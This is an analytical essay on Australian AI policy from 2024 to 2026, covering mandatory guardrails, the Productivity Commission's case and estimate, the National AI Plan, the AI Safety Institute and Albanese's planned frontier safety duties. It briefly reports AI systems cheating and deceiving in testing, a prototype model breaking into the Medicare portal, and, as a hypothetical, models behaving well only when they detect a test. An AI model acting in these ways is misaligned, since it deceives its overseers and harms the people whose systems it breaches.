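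The second option was a framework act. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, and other laws would refer to those definitions. Everyone would use the same terms, the government could update them in one place, and companies would find it harder to exploit differences between laws. Australia already had a model in the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard investigation and enforcement powers for other laws to adopt.

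Under a framework act, no regulator could enforce the guardrails until Parliament amended another law to refer to the act. Even then, the regulator would have only its existing powers and penalties. If those powers covered employers but not software companies, the maker of the CV scanner would still have no duty to test it. Several departments would also have to change their laws at about the same time.

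The third option was a stand-alone AI act with its own definitions, duties and enforcement, overseen by an independent regulator, either a new one or an existing one with more powers. This was the only option that would reliably reach developers in every sector. It would also bring Australia closest to the EU and Canadian approaches and concentrate expertise in one body, which could help other regulators.

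Setting up that regulator would take time and money, and a new act could overlap with existing laws. To address the overlap, the department proposed letting a sector's own law take precedence where it gave equal or better protection. For example, medical device software might stay entirely under the existing medical regulator.

The department did not name a preferred option, but its analysis leaned towards the third, a new act. It described the gaps in the first two options as built into their design, but said careful drafting could reduce the overlap caused by a new act. That view was reasonable for the proposal's main purpose, which was to impose duties on developers before they released their products. The case was weaker for businesses that deploy AI in heavily regulated fields such as finance, where the department acknowledged that many relevant obligations already existed.

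### What the submissions argued

The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Many respondents disagreed on the details but accepted the need for some kind of regulation. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that Australia's laws and enforcement systems were not fit for purpose. AusPayNet, which represents the payments industry, also gave general support. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it welcomed the use of principles and the attempt to balance consistency against the needs of different industries.

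The form of legislation was more divisive. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary* favoured amending existing laws or passing a framework act, the options that relied on established regulators. FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations* reports that the Financial Services Union, which represents finance workers, backed dedicated legislation for the whole economy. Each group had an interest in its position, since technology companies would deal with regulators they knew, while a union could expect a general act to protect workers whose industry had no strong regulator.

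A common concern was that the guardrails would apply too broadly. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendations but asked the government to clarify what it meant by high-risk AI and by general-purpose models. The Tech Council questioned the thresholds and the reliance on self-assessment. For ordinary AI systems, the department could fairly reply that the severity test would exclude minor harms and that exemptions could deal with any remaining low-risk uses. This reply did not work for general-purpose models, because the department proposed to cover all of them regardless of how severe their potential harms were.

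Cost was another concern. The Australian Academy of Science (2024) supported mandatory guardrails as urgently needed but warned against "unnecessary and disproportionate burdens" on research and development. The department accepted that record-keeping could be a major burden, especially for smaller firms, and suggested letting those firms keep less detailed documents. It also expected companies to build on their existing processes and wanted the rules to be similar to those overseas. But it published no estimate of compliance costs with the proposal, so neither supporters nor critics could compare those costs with the harm the guardrails might prevent.

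The AIIA, the industry body that represents technology suppliers, took a middle position. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) asked for clear, risk-based rules that were flexible enough for the industry to innovate and grow. Those aims can conflict, because broad principles adapt more easily than a fixed list of high-risk uses but leave companies less sure whether the rules cover them.

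Some respondents thought the proposal did too little. The Human Technology Institute wanted a regulator to oversee compliance. It also wanted a rebuttable presumption of liability, under which a court would hold a company responsible for a harm unless the company proved otherwise. This would help a job applicant rejected by AI software, who has no access to the software and would struggle to prove how it made its decision. It would also expose companies to claims over harms they had not caused, if they could not prove they were not responsible.

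### The Senate committee chooses a stand-alone act

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report on 26 November 2024, less than eight weeks after submissions closed. It recommended the third option. To define high-risk AI, it combined the department's two proposed approaches. According to the Parliament of Australia, it wanted general principles and a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses. The list would give companies some certainty, and the principles would cover uses that nobody had thought to include.

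The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence had reasons to distrust voluntary disclosure by developers. Its *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* describes how it tried to find out what data Amazon, Google and Meta used to train their models. The committee gave Google a list of 28 products and services and asked which had supplied users' data. Google replied that it trained its models only on publicly available data and referred the senators to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp. Amazon said it did not disclose specific sources. A small business with a voluntary checklist had little chance of getting more from these companies than a parliamentary committee could. The proposed guardrails would have required developers to disclose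 their data sources.

The committee was less precise about which models to regulate. It described frontier models as general-purpose systems that could severely threaten public safety, for example by helping someone design a chemical weapon. But its high-risk list would include all general-purpose models, not just frontier models.

It also went beyond the department's proposal. It called for the definition of high-risk AI to cover any use that affects people's rights at work, and for work health and safety law to apply to AI risks in workplaces. Developers would have to disclose their use of copyrighted works, license them and pay for them. If a largely automated decision about them had serious effects, people would have a right to ask for meaningful information about how it was made.

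After the report, MinterEllison repeated its advice to prepare for regulation. *Increased AI regulation?* (Burrett, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) described the recommendations as a "material shift" towards mandatory rules.

The committee's Coalition members did not support a new act. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds cited the Financial Services Council's concern about red tape and the Governance Institute's preference for adapting existing statutes. The department's plan to give precedence to existing sector laws would have met part of this objection, if regulators could agree on which laws offered equal protection. Settling that question could be a real burden for a bank. The risk of duplicating existing law was a much weaker objection for developers of general-purpose models, because the department had found few Australian rules aimed specifically at AI development.

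The government took 16 months to reply to the committee, tabling its response on 1 April 2026. It answered the recommendation for a dedicated act by saying that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks (Australian Government, 2026).

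## The 2025 National AI Plan and the decision to rely on existing law

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators to manage the risks of AI. Fifteen months earlier, the government had thought those laws inadequate for high-risk AI and so had proposed mandatory guardrails, which the plan did not mention.

### How the guardrails lost support

After Labor won the May 2025 election, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. Husic had told businesses that mandatory guardrails were coming, but he left Ayres no bill and no decision on which of the three legal options to use. In August the government was still preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated Act and bans on the riskiest uses, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

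By then ministers were also worried about productivity, which had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than at any time in 60 years. Treasurer Jim Chalmers held a roundtable on the problem in August 2025. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) reports that Steven Kennedy, the head of the Prime Minister's department, told the meeting the government had tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts for work and had found the ban unenforceable. Middleton describes a government that moved within two years from caution about AI to enthusiasm, while still promising to protect Australians.

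The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, made the fullest argument against the guardrails in its interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The report came out two weeks before the roundtable and was the third of five that the Commission released ahead of the meeting. In *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*, Capital Brief expected the five reports to inform the roundtable discussion.

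The Commission's advice probably influenced the National AI Plan, which took the same approach four months later. But the government did not explain in the plan why it had changed course. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* identifies a partial explanation on the consultation page for the guardrails, where officials wrote that feedback on the proposal had helped shape the plan. This explains little, because many of those who gave feedback had supported regulation.

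### The Productivity Commission's case

The Commission argued that AI creates few wholly new risks. Mostly it makes existing harms, such as fraud and fake sexual images, cheaper to commit and therefore more common. The Commission concluded that the government should look at how much risk AI adds in each kind of use, and then take these steps:

1. Find the gaps. Each agency studies how people use AI in its field, how much harm that could add, and whether the law already deals with it.

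2. Use or amend existing law. Sometimes better enforcement or higher penalties will be enough. In other cases Parliament may need to clarify a definition. The Treasury found, for example, that it may be unclear which business in an AI supply chain counts as the "manufacturer" under consumer law.

3. Write a technology-neutral law if a gap remains. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The offence applies whatever software the offender used.

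4. Write AI-specific law only as a last resort, where the other steps cannot control the risk.

The Productivity Commission's interim report recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until agencies had completed their reviews. The final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), dropped this recommendation because the government had already moved away from the guardrails. According to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, the final report became public on 19 December. This was more than two weeks after the plan was released.

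The Productivity Commission thought the ten guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance but objected to making them compulsory. Mandatory guardrails would apply to high-risk uses even where other laws already controlled the risk. They could also cover common chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whatever people used them for. And they would regulate companies' processes, such as testing and record-keeping, instead of the harm itself.

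The Commission's main example was medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates them, had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules, so a company selling diagnostic software might have to prove the same things twice. But the 2024 proposal would have let equally protective sector laws take precedence. The example also weakens the objection to regulating processes, because the medical device rules also regulate processes and the Commission did not suggest repealing them.

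The Commission cited the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as evidence that regulation can hold back new technology. One study found that after the law took effect, investment in European technology ventures fell by 24% relative to the United States, and another found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence was short-term and that companies may since have adapted. The law also applies to almost any business that handles personal data, so it is a poor guide to the economic effects of rules for high-risk AI alone.

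The Commission also argued that the mere prospect of new rules discourages investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, told the inquiry it wanted clarity about the guardrails, including when they might take effect and who would be legally responsible. A quick decision for or against legislation could have provided that clarity, but pausing the proposal while agencies reviewed dozens of laws would have prolonged the uncertainty. The Commission said a public commitment to use AI-specific law only as a last resort would reassure companies in the meantime.

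It had better support for its finding that there was no international consensus for Australia to join. It surveyed the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counting American states separately. Places with broad AI laws, chiefly the EU, produced 35% of the group's economic output, those with narrower AI laws, including Japan and California, produced 16%, and those that had passed none produced 49%. The interim report had called AI-specific regulation "relatively rare", but on these figures, places producing about half of the OECD's output already had some.

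### The $116 billion estimate

The Commission estimated that AI would probably add at least $116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) over ten years. It started with a cautious estimate for the United States by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the average productivity gain in that activity. The Commission kept the method but changed two assumptions.

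Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with 20% of tasks but would be worth paying for in only 23% of those. The 23% figure came from a study of image-recognition systems at 2022 prices. The Commission raised it to 70% because computing was getting cheaper and many firms could buy a ready-made product. It assumed that half of adoption would be custom systems, profitable for 50% of the tasks, and half would be ready-made ones, profitable for 90%.

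The Commission also changed the assumption about what AI saves. Both estimates assume that AI cuts the labour needed for an affected task by 21.5%. Acemoglu counted only the saving in wages, which make up a little over half of the value produced. The Commission assumed that in half of all cases AI would also save on capital, such as a programmer's laptop and office space, and in those cases it counted the full 21.5%.

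| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where it is worth the cost | 23% | 70% |
| Economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Average productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 2.3% is a gain in multifactor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. To convert it into output, the Commission divided it by 0.53, labour's share of income, and got 4.3%. Applied to a GDP of $2.67 trillion, that gives $116 billion, or about $4,400 a person. The Commission described this as a gain "over the next decade", but it is 4.3% of one year's output, which implies that the economy would produce $116 billion more each year by the end of the decade, not a ten-year total of $116 billion.

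Most of the difference from Acemoglu comes from the assumption about cost. Replacing the Commission's 70% with his 23%, and changing nothing else, lowers the result to about $38 billion. The true figure could also be much higher, because the Commission's estimate leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, and most of the experiments behind it tested older AI models.

The $116 billion estimate does not measure what the guardrails would have cost. The Productivity Commission wrote that it had been unable to estimate the effect of AI regulation directly, and offered the figure as a benchmark for what was at stake. The calculation is the same whether or not the government adopts the guardrails. Using it to argue against them would require an estimate of how much they would reduce Australians' use of AI, which the Commission did not have. The Commission found that Australian businesses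 seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than those abroad, but could not tell how far policy was responsible.

### What the National AI Plan contains

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) has three goals: to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. Under the first, the government wants to attract data centres and support local AI companies. It counted more than $460 million in funding already available or committed to AI, and said investors' planned spending on data centres could exceed $100 billion. The second goal covers help for small businesses, training for workers and the use of AI in public services. The government also gives unions a prominent role and promises consultation before employers introduce AI at work.

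The safety chapter relies on existing law and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. The measures it lists differ a good deal in force:

- Some were already law, such as the ban on sharing fake sexual images and the enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act.
- Some were reviews. The Treasury had found that consumers had the same protections for AI products as for others, while work on health care, copyright and privacy continued.
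- Some were only ideas under consideration, such as further limits on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

Like the Commission, the plan calls for agencies to look for gaps, but it sets them no deadline. It also makes every organisation that develops or uses AI "responsible for identifying and responding to AI harms", with no penalty for those that do neither. It refers businesses to the voluntary guidance of October 2025 for practical advice.

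The plan does not adopt or reject mandatory guardrails, or refer to the 2024 consultation. Readers had to infer the decision from the emphasis on existing law. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the government had abandoned the guardrails. Ministers kept the option of legislating later. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms called for more regulation, but did not describe what kind of evidence would be enough.

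Scott Morrison's conservative Coalition government released the previous federal strategy, the AI Action Plan, in June 2021. Like the 2025 plan, it was mainly a programme for developing and adopting AI, and it funded the National AI Centre. It relied on the voluntary ethics principles of 2019 for safety. The 2025 plan gives much more space to workers and to harm, and adds a public body to study the risks, but neither plan imposed new legal duties on AI developers. By 2025, however, the government had a detailed proposal for such duties and chose not to use it.

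### The AI Safety Institute's remit

The AI Safety Institute, for which the government had pledged $29.9 million, was the plan's main new safety measure. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources divides the Institute's work into "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and the way its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the model. For upstream risks, the Institute tests models, publishes research and works with similar institutes abroad. For downstream harms, it passes information to the ministers and regulators who can act, and advises where the law needs updating.

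When they announced the Institute, Ayres and Charlton promised that it would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Under the plan, however, it only supports the regulators who enforce the law. Neither the announcement nor the plan gives it power to demand access to a model, order a test or delay a release.

To examine a model before its release, the Institute would therefore have to ask the developer, who could agree, refuse, or offer a limited version for a few days. Once the model was on sale, the Institute could test it as any customer could, but without seeing how the developer had trained it. If it found that the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, it could warn ministers and publish the result. A regulator could step in only if the developer had broken an existing law.

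With voluntary access, developers may share more because the body cannot fine them, and the government could set up an institute without waiting for Parliament. But voluntary access works best with companies that are already inclined to cooperate, and those are not the companies that most need checking.

### Supporters and critics

Industry mostly liked the plan. techpartner.news' *National AI Plan introduced by govt, industry supportive of roadmap* reported that technology vendors and industry bodies welcomed it. ACS, the professional association for technology workers, praised its national coordination in *Australia's New National AI Plan* (2025) but asked for more investment in skills. Business groups had already told the Commission that mandatory rules should wait until agencies had finished looking for gaps. Their best argument was about sectors with strong regulators, such as banking.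 Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, pointed out that many existing financial rules apply to a bank whether or not it uses AI.

Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) accused the government of giving in to large technology companies. The campaign group saw some good in the plan, including stronger regulators and continued work on privacy, but called these aspirations rather than commitments. It wanted separate AI legislation that would apply before systems hurt people. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* had made a similar objection to the Commission's interim report, arguing that delay could expose people to significant harm while the reviews went on.

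The Gradient Institute (2025), which researches responsible AI, complained that the Commission's recommendations on AI "are not about AI". Proportionate, technology-neutral rules are a sensible aim for almost any product, but that principle does not establish whether AI has features that make ordinary law ineffective. The ADM+S research centre argued in its submission to the Commission that AI does have such features, because AI systems are so opaque and their supply chains so complicated that existing laws become extremely difficult to apply. The Commission replied that this was not true of every law, and that the guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. This is a good reason to supplement the guardrails, but it only weakly supports having none.

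Many critics accepted most of the Commission's method and disputed only the order of the steps. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, for example, supported the search for gaps, and the Commission listed the Council among those with reservations about a pause. The Human Technology Institute proposed amending priority laws and developing the guardrails at the same time. The Commission objected that officials would then be designing the guardrails without knowing which gaps to fill. This concern is reasonable for banks and hospitals, where the government would have had to fit new duties around many existing ones, but it matters much less for the companies that build general-purpose models, which had few existing duties.

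### Which law made a foreign developer test its model?

If an American company had finished a new general-purpose model in early 2026 and planned to offer it to Australians online, none of the laws described in the plan would have required it to let an independent body test the model before release.

Consumer law could help a customer whom the product had misled or injured, but only after the sale. Privacy law would govern how the company handled personal information, and the online safety codes dealt with harmful material on the internet. Neither provided a general test of what a model could do, such as whether it could break into a computer network. Financial regulators gave banks guidance on using AI, but that guidance did not bind the company that built the model. The government's security policy set requirements for agencies to meet before approving an AI system. An agency could reject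 the model under this policy, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

Medical device law came closest, because manufacturers must meet safety requirements before they sell a device. If the company had marketed its model for diagnosing cancer, the TGA could have asked for evidence that it worked. A general-purpose model sold for writing, programming and conversation would not normally be a medical device, even if some customers asked it about their symptoms.

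A supporter of the plan could reply that the law does not necessarily need a testing duty. Using the model to commit fraud would still be illegal, and the company might have tested it anyway, for its own reasons or to satisfy a foreign government. On this view, Australia should add a duty only if it has some reason to think an extra test would prevent enough harm to justify the cost. But criminal law is of limited use against an anonymous attacker overseas, and Australian officials cannot enforce another country's testing rules or insist on seeing the results.

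The Productivity Commission itself gave cars as an example of where general law is not enough. Australia requires each model of car to meet national design rules before anyone can import it, because the government decided technology-neutral law could not deal adequately with vehicle defects. The buyer cannot inspect the design of the brakes, the manufacturer is often abroad, and a fault can injure many people before a court hears the first case. Much the same is true of AI models. The Commission's reasoning therefore plausibly supports AI-specific law on testing by frontier developers, even if it does not support AI-specific rules for the whole economy.

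The Commission was unlikely to find this gap, however, because it divided the search by how AI is used. The TGA looked at medical devices, the Treasury at consumer law and the health department at health care. A general-purpose model has no single use, so no regulator had the job of deciding whether it was safe to release. Under the plan, only the AI Safety Institute would study the model itself, and the developer could refuse it access.

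## Albanese's argument that legislation must keep pace with the technology

On 15 July 2026, seven months after the National AI Plan, Albanese announced at the University of Sydney a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He argued that Australia should not try to legislate for every risk in advance, and needed a framework flexible enough to keep up with change. But most of the rules he described that day concerned data centres and copyright, and none would have required developers to test their models.

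### What the July standards would have made mandatory

The framework began with data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run AI models. The government had published expectations for them in March 2026, and The New Daily (2026) reported that Albanese would strengthen these with legislation. He wanted the companies behind the next generation of large data centres to:

- underwrite new power supply, which means committing the money that gets it built;
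- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid, so that homes and businesses do not have to;
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure;
- follow rules on location, so that data centres do not compete with new housing.

In a media release on the same day, Albanese and colleagues added that data centres would have to cut their power use when the grid needed it.

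Albanese also promised that no company could train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist having control over the work's use and price. Part of this promise was to keep existing protection. The Labor government had already rejected a copyright exemption that would have let AI companies use protected work for free, as the ADM+S Centre noted in its analysis of the speech.

A company could meet all of these substantial duties and still sell a model that helps people break into a hospital's computers. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that the standards "must also deal with the systems themselves", especially in health, justice, defence and other areas where errors can cause serious harm. Ministers handled consumer safety separately in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a list that Rowland, Wells and colleagues issued after the speech.

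Albanese set up the Office of AI on the day of the speech because, he said, the government had been responding to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The energy minister was negotiating with the states, the Attorney-General was consulting on copyright, and other ministers were working on jobs, schools and chatbots. The Office was to bring this work together. Albanese compared it with the coordinated approaches governments had developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s.

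Albanese also needed the support of the states, which control most planning decisions and have large powers over electricity and water. He said he would seek their agreement at National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the state premiers and territory chief ministers. National Cabinet was due to discuss the standards on 26 August, the day after he promoted a single national framework in a speech to the Business Council of Australia, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). Its agreements commit governments politically but do not change the law, so parliaments would still have to act.

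The November safety duties depend much less on the states. The Constitution lets the federal Parliament make laws about foreign corporations, and about trading and financial corporations formed in Australia. That covers almost any company likely to sell a frontier model. Even so, the government plans to put these duties in the same legislation as the rules on data centres and copyright. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, a statement from Australia's main union body, describes the new protections and the regulator as part of the AI Standards legislation. A single package makes it easier to bargain with companies that want to build in Australia. But a fight over copyright, already a major point of contention, could also delay the unrelated safety rules.

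### The argument step by step

Albanese did not set out his case as a formal argument, but the July speech contains all the parts of one:

1. Australia cannot stop AI. "No Government can turn back the clock, or press pause on all of this," he said. Trying would cost the country the benefits and leave it exposed to "risks created elsewhere".

2. Australia has bargaining power, but only for a while. AI needs land, energy and computing power, so a country can set terms before companies build. It cannot let them build "whatever they want, wherever they want" and then reopen negotiations.

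3. Governments acted too late on social media. Albanese asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had limited children's access a decade earlier.

4. Trying to write a law for "every possible eventuality or risk" would drive investment away.

5. The rules must therefore be binding from the start and also adjustable, to give Australia "the flexibility to keep pace with change – and get out in front of it".

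Acting early can make good rules harder to write, because the government knows less about what it is regulating. Albanese proposes to pass the binding part now and change the details later. The case for acting early therefore depends on a quick and reliable way to update the rules, which the speech did not describe.

In a speech on AI safety, Charlton, the assistant minister, made a more specific case for acting early. He said AI systems were already cheating and deceiving in ways their creators had not intended, and that the time to deal with this was while it was "still confined to the testing lab". This is a better reason than the scarcity of land and power because it concerns the models themselves. But the behaviour may not stay in the lab for long. The Straits Times reported that the OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal in June was a prototype still in training.

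In August, The New Daily (2026) published a commentary disputing the claim that nobody can stop AI. It argued that people and institutions design, fund, train and regulate AI systems, and that calling the technology unstoppable hides their choices. Albanese agreed with much of this. He said in the same speech that being unable to stop change "does not render us powerless", and listed choices about where companies could build and whose work they could use. The disagreement is about which choices are available. Australia could refuse to approve a data centre or keep a product off its market, but it could not stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

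Albanese was less careful in *Television interview*, when the ABC's 7.30 programme asked him what was driving the change. He said Australia could either let AI take its course "without any control or regulation" or shape the change. This left out the option his own government had chosen in its December 2025 plan, which relied on privacy, consumer and other laws that already applied to AI. To justify the new framework, he had to show that those laws were not enough, and a comparison with no regulation does not show that.

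The social media example gives Albanese's argument only limited support. In September 2024 he announced a ban on accounts for children under 16, and he later said that more than 20 countries had since introduced or were introducing their own age limits. Their interest shows that a country of Australia's size can influence others, but not how well the ban works or how much harm an earlier one would have prevented. The example also supports acting early better than it supports making rules adjustable. An age limit is a simple rule that rarely needs updating, whereas rules for frontier AI have to identify dangerous abilities, some of which nobody has yet seen.

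Keeping pace with the technology could also mean making the rules either stricter or looser. In July, Albanese presented flexibility partly as a benefit to investors. He said Australia would deal with issues in real time "without the bureaucracy having to contemplate every modification", and companies would get faster approvals. In November, flexibility meant that companies would have to follow the standards as they changed. Officials would then have to consider many modifications, because they cannot update a standard without studying how the models have changed.

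The pace of technology may not fully explain the timing either. Rintoul reported in *Anthony Albanese’s artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation* that union officials were expected to lobby for tighter controls at Labor's national conference later in July. Capital Brief judged that the speech was aimed partly at investors and artists but mostly at unions, and that it prevented a fight with them. This account would explain why a government that had preferred existing law in December promised new law in July, though Albanese's argument could still be right.

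### How ministers put it in November

Albanese repeated parts of the argument when he announced the safety duties on 10 November. "You can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening," he told reporters. He also said the law "needs to get ahead of" a very fast-changing world and in some cases catch up with it, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). At the same press conference, Tony Burke, the Minister for Cybersecurity and Home Affairs, said the government had to ensure that "our laws and our systems keep pace with the technology". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Burke also wanted the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers did.

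Parliament can catch up with the technology by fixing a gap that an incident has exposed, such as a missing duty to report a breach. Getting ahead of the technology is a different task, because someone has to predict which abilities will become dangerous and require precautions against them. The Medicare breach gave Albanese good evidence of a gap, but much less evidence that Australian officials could predict the next one.

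Albanese also called Australia a "first mover". This is defensible for a single framework that combines data centres, copyright and AI safety, but misleading for AI safety alone, since the European Union had already legislated for general-purpose models and California had passed its own AI laws. Albanese himself said in July that Australia could learn from what other countries were doing, which is an advantage of legislating later.

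### The duty to follow changing standards

One of the six November duties would make this argument part of the law. According to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), frontier AI companies would have to "respond to changing standards and rules in line with technological shifts". The privacy association's list left out this duty and counted cybersecurity safeguards as a separate requirement, so the version in So (2026) probably matches the government's six.

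The word "respond" could describe a weak duty or a strong one. Suppose a standard requires developers to test whether a model can break into a computer network, and researchers later discover that some models behave well only when they detect a test. Under a weak duty, a developer might have to consider the discovery but could decide its existing tests were good enough. Under a strong duty, the regulator could add a test for this behaviour, set a deadline and penalise any developer that missed it. Only the strong duty would let the government keep pace with the technology, because the weak one leaves the decision to the developer.

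The government has not said how it would change the standards. If the Act leaves the details to someone else, Australia has three common ways of writing them:

- A minister makes rules. Ministers answer to Parliament for what they decide, but this government also wants investment from the companies it would be regulating.
- A regulator makes standards. Its staff are likely to understand the models better than a minister does, but voters cannot remove them.
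- Companies draft a code, which a regulator approves and enforces. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, works partly in this way and can impose a standard if the industry's code is inadequate. Developers know their own models best, but they have an obvious reason to write lenient rules.

A minister could add a new test by signing a rule and registering it, and the rule would normally take effect the next day.

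Parliament keeps some control through a process called disallowance, which the Legislation Act 2003 sets out. It applies to most rules and standards that create binding law:

1. The government presents the new rule to both chambers within six sitting days of registering it.

2. Any member of either chamber then has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow the rule, or part of it.

3. If that chamber passes the motion, the rule stops having effect. The same happens if the motion is still unresolved 15 sitting days after the notice.

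4. The government cannot make substantially the same rule again for six months unless that chamber agrees.

Either chamber can disallow a rule on its own, which matters because Labor has no majority in the Senate. But Parliament sits for only part of the year, so 15 sitting days can take months. The rule applies in the meantime, so a developer might change its testing to comply with a standard that the Senate then removes. Neither chamber can use disallowance to rewrite a rule, so senators who think a testing standard is sensible but too narrow can only keep it or strike it out.

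Two details of the Legislation Act could cause problems for this framework. Some rules made for joint schemes between the federal and state governments are exempt from disallowance unless Parliament provides otherwise. Albanese wants one national framework with the states, so standards made under it could be exempt, depending on how officials draft the bill. The Act also normally prevents a rule from adopting an outside document "as in force from time to time". If an Australian standard required developers to follow an international testing standard, it would refer to the version that existed when the minister made the rule, even after the international body published a better one, until someone updated the rule. Parliament can allow automatic updates, but that would let a foreign or private body change Australian law.

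### Objections and replies

Companies can reasonably complain that they cannot plan for rules that keep changing. A developer might spend a year on a model and find near the end that it needs a new kind of test. The Productivity Commission had warned that even the prospect of regulation could discourage investment. Albanese anticipated this complaint by promising "certainty for growth, for jobs and for investment", but he did not explain how that fits with flexibility. Parliament could answer it better by making the process for changing the rules predictable, for example by requiring consultation, a notice period and longer deadlines for models already in training, with a faster route for urgent dangers.

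The government has created more uncertainty than a well-run system of standards would. Charlton said the National AI Plan was the "central instrument" for giving business certainty about regulation. But seven months after releasing the plan, the government announced a mandatory framework, and four months later it added the safety duties. OpenAI has not publicly opposed the duties. It reportedly said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation, which would give it a chance to influence the details.

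A more serious objection is that the bill might leave the regulator to define a frontier AI company, choose the tests and decide what counts as an incident, so that members vote on little more than the bill's aim. Disallowance only partly answers this, because Parliament can disallow a rule only after it is made, and somebody has to notice the problem in time. Parliament could do better by setting the definition of a frontier AI company, the maximum penalties and the limits of the regulator's powers in the Act, and leaving only technical matters such as test methods to the standards. A definition based on computing power might still go out of date, but Parliament should decide any change to who must obey the law, even if that takes longer.

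Supporters of technology-neutral law would say it avoids the problem of keeping pace because it does not need updating for each new model. The Productivity Commission preferred to rely on existing law, as did the Australian Government (2026) in its reply to the Senate committee. Technology-neutral law remains effective when the harm is familiar and a person caused it, but it is less reliable when a model acts in a way its developer did not intend. Burke said in November that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". ABC News reported that it was not clear whether the Medicare portal breach had broken any Australian law.

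Neither side has said much about a middle option, in which Parliament would require developers to take every reasonably practicable precaution, as Australian work health and safety law already requires of employers. What is reasonably practicable changes as knowledge improves, so this duty would keep pace without being rewritten. But a developer might learn whether its precautions had been enough only from a court, years after releasing a model. With detailed standards, developers would know sooner. The two could work together, with standards for known dangers and a general duty for those the standards had missed.

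The hardest objection for Albanese to answer is that Australia depends on models that foreign companies build overseas. His claim about bargaining power rests on geography, which makes sense for data centres, because a company that wants to use Australian land and electricity has to accept Australian conditions. But a company can train a model in the United States and sell access to it online without using either. OpenAI did not need Australian approval to train the model that entered the Medicare portal, and it had not yet released that model as a product.

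Albanese replies that the standards would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The threat of losing access to the Australian market would have some influence, particularly on OpenAI, which is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. But carrying out the threat would also hurt Australian businesses and agencies that rely on the company's models, and both sides know this. A fine is a more believable threat than a ban, provided the company has enough money or property in Australia for the government to collect it.

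Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, drew a different conclusion from the country's dependence on foreign developers. She supported the November standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, which meant attracting "training compute", the computers that developers use to build models. According to So, she named copyright licensing as the first and main barrier. If she is right, two parts of Albanese's framework conflict, because strong protection for artists would keep away the companies that would give the safety regulator more power by coming to Australia. He could still choose to protect artists, but the government would then have to rely more on fines, market access and cooperation with other countries.

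Albanese seemed to recognise this limit after the breach became public. In September, Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that Albanese had stressed the need for global safeguards. A standard that matched those of larger markets would be cheaper for developers to follow and harder for them to refuse. It would also make the speed of Australia's updates depend on decisions in other countries.

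### How fast the government itself has moved

Albanese argued that legislation must keep pace with the technology, but his government proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024 and still had no AI safety duties in force in early December 2026.

| Period | Months | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 15 | From proposing mandatory guardrails to relying on existing law |
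| December 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | From existing law to mandatory rules, mainly for data centres and copyright |
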